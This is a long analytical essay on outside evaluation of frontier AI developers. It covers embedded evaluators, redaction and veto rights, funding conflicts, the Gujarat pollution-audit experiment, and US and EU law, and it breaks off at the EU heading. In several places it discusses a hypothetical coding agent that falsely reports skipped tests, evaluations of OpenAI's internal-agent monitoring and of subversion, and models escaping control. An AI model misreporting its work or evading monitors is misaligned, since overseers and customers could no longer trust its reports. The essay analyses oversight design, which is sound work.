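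Security rules can make it harder to check an evaluator's independence. Anthropic requires METR's embedded team to work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This limits how far secrets can spread, but it also makes outside review difficult. Charnock and colleagues suggest that when evaluators stay a long time, colleagues outside the company should review their findings to check that they haven't grown too sympathetic to it. One solution would be to clear one or two reviewers who visit every few months and have no other contact with the developer.

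### Redaction, vetoes and delay

A *redaction right* is a developer's contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's report. Developers sometimes also have a veto, which lets them block the whole report. The two powers damage the evidence in different ways.

Suppose again that a customer thinks half of all coding agents meet the limit, and that an evaluator passes every good agent and 10% of bad ones. Developers can veto a report but not edit it, and they publish every pass and suppress every failure. A published pass still raises the customer's estimate of the chance that an agent meets the limit to about 91%, because the veto doesn't cause more bad agents to pass.

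The veto instead makes it harder to interpret the absence of a report. Suppose half of developers commission a review, regardless of how good their agents are. A customer who sees no report can't tell whether the agent failed or nobody tested it, so the customer's estimate falls only to 34%. If the customer knew that a review had taken place, they could infer from the missing report that the agent had failed. Charnock and colleagues think that merely stating that a review occurred is a very weak form of disclosure, and worry that people would take it as reassuring. They are right that most readers won't reason like this customer, and a developer might also block a report because of a dispute over secrets. But the statement takes almost no effort to publish and makes a veto harder to abuse.

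Redaction can make a published report less reliable. If developers could redact half of all failing reports enough to make them look like passes, 55% of bad agents would appear to pass instead of 10%. An apparent pass would then raise the customer's estimate of the chance that an agent is good to only about 65%.

A contract can prevent most of this damage by limiting redactions to narrow categories and letting the evaluator state whether the redacted material affects its conclusions. METR's Frontier Risk Report states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can then rely on those conclusions without seeing the redacted material.

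Evaluators had weaker rights in some of their earlier work at OpenAI. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms, though the investigators explained how significant the redactions were. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

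Most agreements let the developer read a report before publication so it can correct factual errors. Without a deadline, the developer can also use this right to delay bad news. If the developer of the coding agent updates it monthly and takes two months to review a report, customers will read about a version that is two updates old, and the developer could dismiss the findings as out of date. Charnock and colleagues suggest a time-limited review, and METR also asked for timely publication in its October proposal.

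### Escalation and legal protection

An escalation clause names the people who will hear disputes between an evaluator and a developer about access, redactions or whether a problem needs fixing. Transluce first takes a complaint to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

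Under this arrangement, secrecy can't keep a serious finding from the board. Its value depends on whether the committee is willing and able to overrule the company's managers. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a step in which evaluators report exceptionally serious and unresolved problems to a government body. They accept that this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary, since a developer that fears such a report can decline to host evaluators.

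A formal escalation process is not always necessary. METR's public report on its March 2026 pilot at Anthropic describes none, yet Anthropic fixed one of the bugs METR found in less than 24 hours. Formal rules matter more when a fix is expensive or would delay a release.

Evaluators also need legal protection from the developer. Testing a monitoring system can involve bypassing security controls, which would normally break a company's terms of use and perhaps the law. A *safe harbour* is a contractual promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without one, evaluators may avoid the most revealing tests or soften what they write about them. A narrow scope can also discourage them, because an evaluator who follows a strange log into a system the contract doesn't mention may lose both the right to be there and the protection from being sued.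 Transluce's public summary of its terms mentions no safe harbour, though the contract may include one.

Developers may also fear that an evaluator's notes will end up in a lawsuit. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. The contract can require the evaluator to warn the developer of any legal demand for the notes and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential, but it can't guarantee that the court will agree. It also shouldn't stop evaluators from using any legal whistleblowing rights they have.

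### The 2026 agreements compared

Anthropic announced its arrangements for outside evaluators on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI followed on 16 November. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and METR is in the third tier. OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of its four assessors.

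| Agreement | Subject and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Limited | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | Wider investigations | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly dispute redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risk levels, incidents and company practices; six staff, ongoing | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |
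| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four claims about subversion; six people for four months | Relevant code, data, training results and checkpoints; employees whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof |
| OpenAI and Transluce | In-house alignment evaluations; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can seek redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
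| OpenAI and METR | The largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of monitoring planned | Checkpoints, training and evaluation records, monitoring records | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Goodfire publishes lessons as it goes, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

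Under the agreements that address the point, no developer can remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo's terms rule this out explicitly. But OpenAI can remove the evidence behind an Apollo conclusion if that evidence is confidential, and most of what happens inside an AI company is confidential. For example, Apollo might be allowed to publish that training encouraged subversion but not to describe the training.

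Probably the most damaging term in Transluce's contract is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, at least one of which Transluce will have access to. Suppose it found false reports in 1 task per 1,000 with the released coding agent and in 20 per 1,000 with an unreleased successor. OpenAI's board committee would see both figures, but the public would see only the first. Developers can reasonably want to keep unreleased products secret, but the attack on Hugging Face involved OpenAI's internal models, so some of the most serious risks come from the models the ban covers. A better term would let Transluce publish these results once the model was released or a fixed period had passed, whichever came first.

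### The October negotiations

Outside evaluators did not get these publication rights easily. In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared that reports would leak trade secrets. METR published its proposal on 14 October, calling on developers to be open about redactions and limits on access. A day later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

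METR said its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It isn't public how much of the final agreement came from METR's bargaining and how much from the attention the talks attracted. Either way, METR, a well-known evaluator negotiating in public, got much better terms than it and Redwood Research had accepted at OpenAI that summer. A smaller organisation that needed the work might not get such good terms.

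### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

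Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. Balesni feared this would lead the company to cut corners on safety out of public view. OpenAI disputed the two researchers' characterisation. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because nobody has published the messages or the details of the alleged violations. Both accounts could be true, since an employee could break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something important. The dismissals could weaken later assessments whatever the reason for them. Employees who don't know what they can safely tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may mistake their silence for a lack of problems.

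A contract can set out what staff may share with an outside evaluator and promise not to punish them for sharing it. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. That is clearer than a list of approved people, but a written promise would protect employees better than encouragement does.

### Is OpenAI's access "employee-like"?

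On 12 September, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to host embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retract quietly. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors would investigate.

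Some of these critics have an interest in the dispute. OpenAI had just dismissed Korbak, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright. But Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which supports OpenAI's claim that these are first steps.

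The critics are right about the pledge. An employee studying false reports could message any engineer, read old discussions of the problem, and rely on the answer without a formal attestation. In its reply, OpenAI explains why it started with less, but doesn't show that it has delivered what Altman promised. OpenAI also said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz points out that it may have met those commitments without meeting the pledge.

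Altman's phrase is also too vague to verify, because employees have very different permissions and many at a large company can't see its training code. "The same access as a named in-house team" would be a better promise, because an evaluator could check it. Anthropic came close to making that promise when it compared METR's access to that of its own risk-assessment teams and listed the exceptions.

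### Protecting trade secrets

Developers' fears about trade secrets are reasonable. An evaluator can learn explicit facts, such as how much computing a training run used, and pick up tacit knowledge, such as how the company's engineers approach a problem. Even an evaluator who keeps every document confidential could carry that tacit knowledge to their next client or employer. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because METR's evaluators may also work with other companies, but it will generally try to share details after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

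Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with secrets from several AI developers would be a more attractive target than most organizations its size.

Keeping the evidence on the developer's premises deals with much of this risk. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, the company's staff accompanied both evaluators, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Similarly, in American patent lawsuits, one side's experts read the other's source code on a secured computer at the offices of the owner's lawyers. They can't take copies, and the owner logs every inspection. Companies planning a merger put sensitive information in a "clean room", an isolated place or computer system from which nobody can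 remove material.

Evaluators could also inspect only a random sample of the training material. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research suggested this because it considers such material sensitive mainly in bulk. Suppose the coding agent learned from 10,000 training exercises, and 5% of them rewarded false reports. An evaluator who examined 100 at random, or 1% of the material, would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one flawed exercise. If only 10 of the 10,000 exercises had the flaw, the chance would be about 10%. Sampling is therefore better at finding widespread problems than rare ones, and it works only if the evaluator draws the sample.

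None of this helps when the information a company wants to keep secret is also the evidence. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that developers and evaluators clash over information that a company considers crucial intellectual property but that can also be relevant to a model's risks. The redactions in METR's study of Anthropic's pace of development are an example.

In such cases, outsiders have to rely on someone who has seen the full version. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged the company's redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. An evaluator's own report could be checked in the same way. A second evaluator who had no part in the original work could read the full version and confirm that each redaction fell into a permitted category.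 A few more people would then see the redacted material, but far fewer than if it were published.

### How the agreements compare with proposed standards

Researchers and evaluators have begun to propose standards, but no developer has to follow them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues cite the Forum for three minimum requirements of independence: evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer or rewards that depend on their findings.

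Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier need the company's approval to publish, so the tier fails the requirement of editorial control. It also fails Anthropic's own criteria for outside evaluators, which include the freedom to publish. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the current one. Transluce's contract meets the editorial control requirement for released models but not for internal ones.

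Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, set a more demanding standard. They want embedded assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. They also recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer should make a senior employee formally responsible for responding, send serious or unresolved concerns to its board, and publish which recommendations it will adopt and why it has rejected the others. The three agreements with the most public detail meet some of their recommendations:

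| Recommendation | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same access as staff doing similar work | Nearly | No | No |
| More access on request, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse | Partly: Anthropic decides case by case on architecture | Partly: OpenAI can refuse on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | No: OpenAI decides, but Transluce reports refusals |
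| Continuous work | Yes | No, four months | No, six weeks, with a follow-up planned |
| Evaluator controls its conclusions | Yes | Yes, with limits on staff statements | Only for released models |
| Narrow redactions | Yes, in categories fixed in advance | Partly, because they can cover confidential evidence | Partly, because they can cover any non-public information |
| Evaluator can explain the effect of redactions | Yes, without revealing the content | Yes | Yes |

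METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest on paper. Its main weakness concerns model architecture, which can matter to safety. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, METR would need to know about it to judge whether monitors still work.

A third standard is the scale of AI Assurance Levels for audits, AAL-1 to AAL-4, from Brundage and colleagues, who consider only the lower two levels feasible so far. They recommend AAL-1, which represents the best of current practice, as a baseline for all developers of leading models. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company.

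METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, since it covers incidents and company practices as well as models. Apollo's and Transluce's assessments may go as deep on their chosen questions, but they cover too little of the company to reach that level. The attestation rule also makes Apollo rely on OpenAI's word for some of what it publishes, which is the kind of dependence AAL-2 is meant to reduce.

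Even under good terms, the evaluator would rely on the developer to provide complete records, which OpenAI at first failed to do in the Hugging Face investigation. A contract for testing the coding agent could let the evaluator pull logs directly from the developer's systems and check a random sample against customers' own records. That would make it much harder for the developer to omit the runs with false reports, on purpose or by mistake.

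## Does it matter who pays and chooses the evaluator?

An evaluator with the right to publish bad results may still soften them if the developer decides whether to hire it again. This conflict of interest is common in other industries. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) looked for an audit market in which the audited party doesn't hire the auditor directly, but couldn't name one.

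### How payment and selection bend findings

The most obvious pressure on an evaluator is the fear of losing repeat business, which exists even if the developer makes no threats. Suppose an evaluator earns a profit of $100,000 a year from testing the coding agent and hopes to keep the work for five years. If honestly reporting a failure raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 60%, the report costs the evaluator $250,000 in expected profit.

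Developers can also shop for a lenient evaluator. When they do, evaluators known for leniency attract clients, and an evaluator that has effectively agreed on the result in advance can save money by skipping the measurements.

Developers who shop among evaluators can mislead customers even if every evaluator is honest. In the earlier example, an evaluator passed every good agent and 10% of bad ones, so a pass raised a customer's estimate of the chance that the agent was good from 50% to 91%. Suppose developers privately hire five such evaluators and publish one pass if they get any. If the evaluators' errors are independent, a bad agent gets at least one pass 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and a published pass raises the customer's estimate to only 71%.

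An evaluator's other commercial ties can matter more than its testing fee. An evaluator that earns $1 million from testing a model and $50 million from helping companies install it has a much stronger reason to protect the installation business. The bias may also be unconscious. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman and others, who suggest that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

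### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the scheme that Duflo and colleagues studied, each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and smoke, and reported to the state regulator.

As safeguards, the scheme barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

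The researchers and the regulator tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. From 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, they picked about half at random and changed four things:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment:** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
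- **Repeat checks:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants again in a random 20% of cases, typically about ten days after the audit.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

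Under the old system, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within its legal limit. For particles in smoke, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, but repeat checks found 59% above the limit. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

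The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise the estimate, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1% of readings are capped.

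The dirtiest plants made almost all the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. They also couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this incentive had its own effect.

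The changes probably depended on each other. Without repeat checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers, and a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients if auditors had not been assigned at random. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the checkers might have started to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

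The most useful finding for AI is that the same audit firms behaved differently under different rules. Even an evaluator with an excellent record could write a softer report about a developer that chooses and pays it than about a company with no power over its income. The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI, because many auditors in Gujarat were already inventing readings before the rules changed, which is much worse than anything known about the leading AI evaluators.

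An unusually low price is a warning sign in both settings. If an evaluator offered to certify the coding agent for $3,000, half the computing cost of 3,000 runs, customers should ask whether it did the runs or someone else paid for the computing.

The pollution results also suggest that honest reports change behaviour mainly when they have consequences. If an evaluator finds that an agent makes 10 false reports per 1,000 tasks, but the finding affects neither the agent's release nor its sales, the developer may just keep selling it.

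The biggest difference is that pollution is easy to measure again. A second team can return to the same chimney ten days later with the same instruments. A simple test through an API can also be repeated, as long as the developer keeps the tested version available. The six-day investigation of the attack on Hugging Face would be much harder to repeat, partly because a second team would be interviewing employees who already knew what the first had asked.

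Repeat tests for rare failures are also noisy. An agent exactly at the limit makes three false reports in 3,000 tasks on average, but about 5% of honest evaluators running that many tasks would find none and 8% would find six or more. Paying evaluators for matching a single repeat test would therefore reward luck. The Gujarat formula had less of this problem because it averaged the differences for several pollutants.

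Random assignment is also harder with so few evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same job, but in AI an expert in virology can't easily replace an expert in monitoring systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's affairs, and these longer assignments would suit embedded assessments.

Finally, the Gujarat plants had to submit an audit or risk closure, although about 30% did not submit one in a typical year. Where evaluation is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can withdraw.

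### Evidence from ratings and financial audit

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and many charge the borrowers they rate, which creates a conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues summarise a study of this conflict by Griffin and Tang (2011), who examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, investments built from bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

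Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is good evidence that payment matters, since a general difference in the agencies' methods wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. But it is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, where researchers assigned the payment models at random.

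Reputation, however, gives evaluators a reason to be accurate. If a bank knows that an evaluator's passes have proved reliable, it will put more weight on the next one, so developers with good agents should pay more for that evaluator's work. In a companion study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat, though the premium clearly wasn't enough to keep auditors there honest.

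Reputation should work better in a market with only a few auditors, because each has more to lose. This is encouraging for AI evaluation, but Duflo and colleagues think recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets don't reliably maintain quality without a regulator. Failures can also be harder to notice in AI than in lending, since investors find out when a borrower defaults but a customer may never learn that a coding agent skipped its tests.

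American reforms have mostly let companies keep choosing and paying their own evaluators. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also recommended requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed. In 2008, rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront. This stops a client from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but the agency still wants the client's next job.

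### How AI evaluators are funded

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would embed evaluators at Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

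Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now because it considers the work urgent. In the long term, it believes "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Having alternatives on each side may make Accenture slightly less dependent on Anthropic's approval.

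The two companies do a lot of other business together. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic (2025) had earlier announced a joint business group built around Claude and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A report that Claude often deceives its users could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales.

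On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a condition that Accenture doesn't meet. Its findings may still be right, since it has its own reasons to find faults before its clients do. A critical report from a company with so much to lose would be very convincing, more so than a favourable one.

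METR relies on donations. It raised $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* (2026), far more than the roughly $17 million from a group of donors that METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from developers. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

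Donors can have conflicts of interest too. Some critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The Protos article covers a Substack writer's allegation that wealth from Anthropic shares reaches METR through charitable foundations, but Protos had not verified it. Even if the allegation is true, a donor who holds shares has less direct influence than a client who can cancel a contract. METR could help readers judge by publishing how much each major donor gives and which donors hold large stakes in developers.

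Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, but OpenAI will cover the computing and provide devices and workspace. An evaluator that depends on free computing may have to stop when the developer decides the evaluator has used enough. Agreeing on a computing budget before the work starts would reduce this problem.

Refusing payment also doesn't remove the fear of losing repeat work. Transluce still has to settle the details of its planned follow-up with OpenAI, and METR needs access to models too. An invitation to return can be worth as much as a fee to a nonprofit whose purpose is to study the most advanced models.

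Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does paid work for developers and names these clients publicly. *Our funding* lists OpenAI, for which it developed the FrontierMath benchmark, and Google DeepMind, for which it evaluated models, but may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Disclosure lets readers treat a finding with more caution, but they can't tell from it how biased the finding is.

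More money won't immediately produce more evaluators. METR is struggling to hire enough researchers despite its funding, and Barnes, who runs it, says it has to compete with AI companies for staff, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* (2026). The shared job market creates another conflict of interest, because an evaluator may hope to work for the developer later. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between evaluators and developers. These would reduce the conflict but might put off some of the few qualified people.

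### Comparing the remedies

Each alternative to payment and selection by the developer removes a different bias:

| Remedy | Bias it reduces | Bias that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funds | Fear of losing the developer's fee | The developer may still choose the evaluator and control access | Administration, and contributions from developers |
| Random assignment | Shopping and the reward for leniency | Side payments and hopes of a later job | Poorer matches between evaluators and tasks |
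| Government payment | Dependence on developers or donors | Political pressure | Public money |
| Insurer payment | Leniency about harms the insurer covers | Neglect of harms that nobody insures | Higher premiums |
| Rotation | Sympathy that grows over a long relationship | A lenient reputation still attracts the next client | Each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems |
| Checks on auditors | Careless or invented results | Mistakes shared by both evaluators, or collusion | Repeating part of the work |

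Rotating evaluators looks like the weakest option on its own. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same plant, though the limit may not have been enforced, and false reports were still common. Rotation is also expensive when evaluators are embedded with the developer. If the developer's staff spend $100,000 worth of time explaining its systems to each new evaluator, changing evaluators every year costs $100,000 a year.

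A pooled fund only works well if developers can't reduce their contributions after a bad report. Matching METR's recent fundraising would take about $142 million a year, or $28 million each from five developers. That is much less than the average of $200 million a year that Anthropic has pledged. Someone other than the developers would have to allocate the money, because an evaluator that relies on developers to choose it has almost the same incentives as one they pay directly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, and a single fund could become one of them.

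Evaluators paid by the government don't depend on developers for income, but officials can fail too. Gujarat introduced private audits because the state's own inspections didn't seem to be working. A government might also discourage evaluators from reporting bad news about a company it relies on for defence or economic growth.

Insurers have reason to want accurate results because they lose money when a lenient evaluator misses a fault. A developer could look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would eventually have to pay claims for the faults it missed. However, the policy limit caps an insurer's losses, so an insurer with €15 million at stake has little reason to pay for a study of whether a model could cause €10 billion of damage.

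Checks on auditors can deter dishonesty if the penalty is large enough. Take the evaluator that would lose $250,000 by honestly reporting a failure. Another organisation repeats a random fifth of its evaluations with 300 new tasks and flags any agent that makes a false report. It would flag an agent with ten times the permitted rate 95% of the time, and one with half the permitted rate 14% of the time. The deterrence condition from the discussion of contracts then requires a penalty of

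$250,000 / (0.2 × (0.95 − 0.14)) ≈ $1.5 million

Losing its accreditation would cost an evaluator with ten similar clients about $5 million in future profit, which is more than enough to deter it, but an evaluator with two clients would lose $1 million, which is not enough. Honest evaluators will sometimes have a result flagged too, so a flag should lead to a larger test before anyone loses accreditation. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees company auditors.

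Randomly assigning evaluators makes these checks more effective. If the developer can't choose its next evaluator, honestly reporting a failure costs the evaluator far less than $250,000, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter dishonest reporting.

For the coding agent, this combination would be quite cheap. A fund could collect a fixed fee from each developer, choose at random among a few qualified evaluators, and pay for the repeat checks. If API access costs $10,000 and the 300 tasks cost about $1,200 to run and check, repeating a fifth of evaluations would add about $2,200 to the average cost of each.

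Embedded assessments need a different arrangement. The fund could choose one evaluator for two or three years, so that the evaluator has time to learn the developer's systems, and have a second evaluator review the evidence instead of repeating the work. The developer would still have to accept the fund's choice, and it will have little reason to do so while it can pick its own evaluator.

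## What outside evaluation does the law require?

As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state with a law requiring AI developers to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement doesn't begin until 2028. The European Union's code of practice calls for its signatories to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The other American measures are disclosure laws, rules for auditors, pledges and bills.

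| Rule | Status | Who is covered | What outsiders check | Who chooses them | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Whether the company follows the Act and its own safety framework | Developer | 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
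| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Signatories with "systemic risk" models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The model's systemic risks | Developer | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Law | Same as Illinois | Nothing compulsory | Developer, if it wants an evaluation | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
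| California SB 813 | Law | Auditors who want state designation | Nothing compulsory | Developer, if it wants an audit | Criteria due by January 2028 | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | Nothing compulsory | Developer, from registered auditors | January 2029 | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
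| White House Accord | Pledge | Six companies | Whether safeguards work | Developer | September 2026 | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Large and very large developers | Compliance and, for the largest, whether the framework is adequate | Developer, from licensed organisations for the largest | Not in force | Not in force |

### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) requires each large developer to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. False reports by a coding agent would rarely meet that definition, so the developer's claim that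 they occur at a rate below 1 in 1,000 would fall outside the audit.

Starting in 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

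The developer pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, but the auditor still has the usual fear of losing repeat business. The Act bars each side from having a financial interest in the other but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a consultancy that sells a developer's products could audit that developer.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can seek them, for violations that include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer could save money by skipping it once and paying the maximum fine of $1 million, but a second violation could cost $3 million. Bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

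### The European Union

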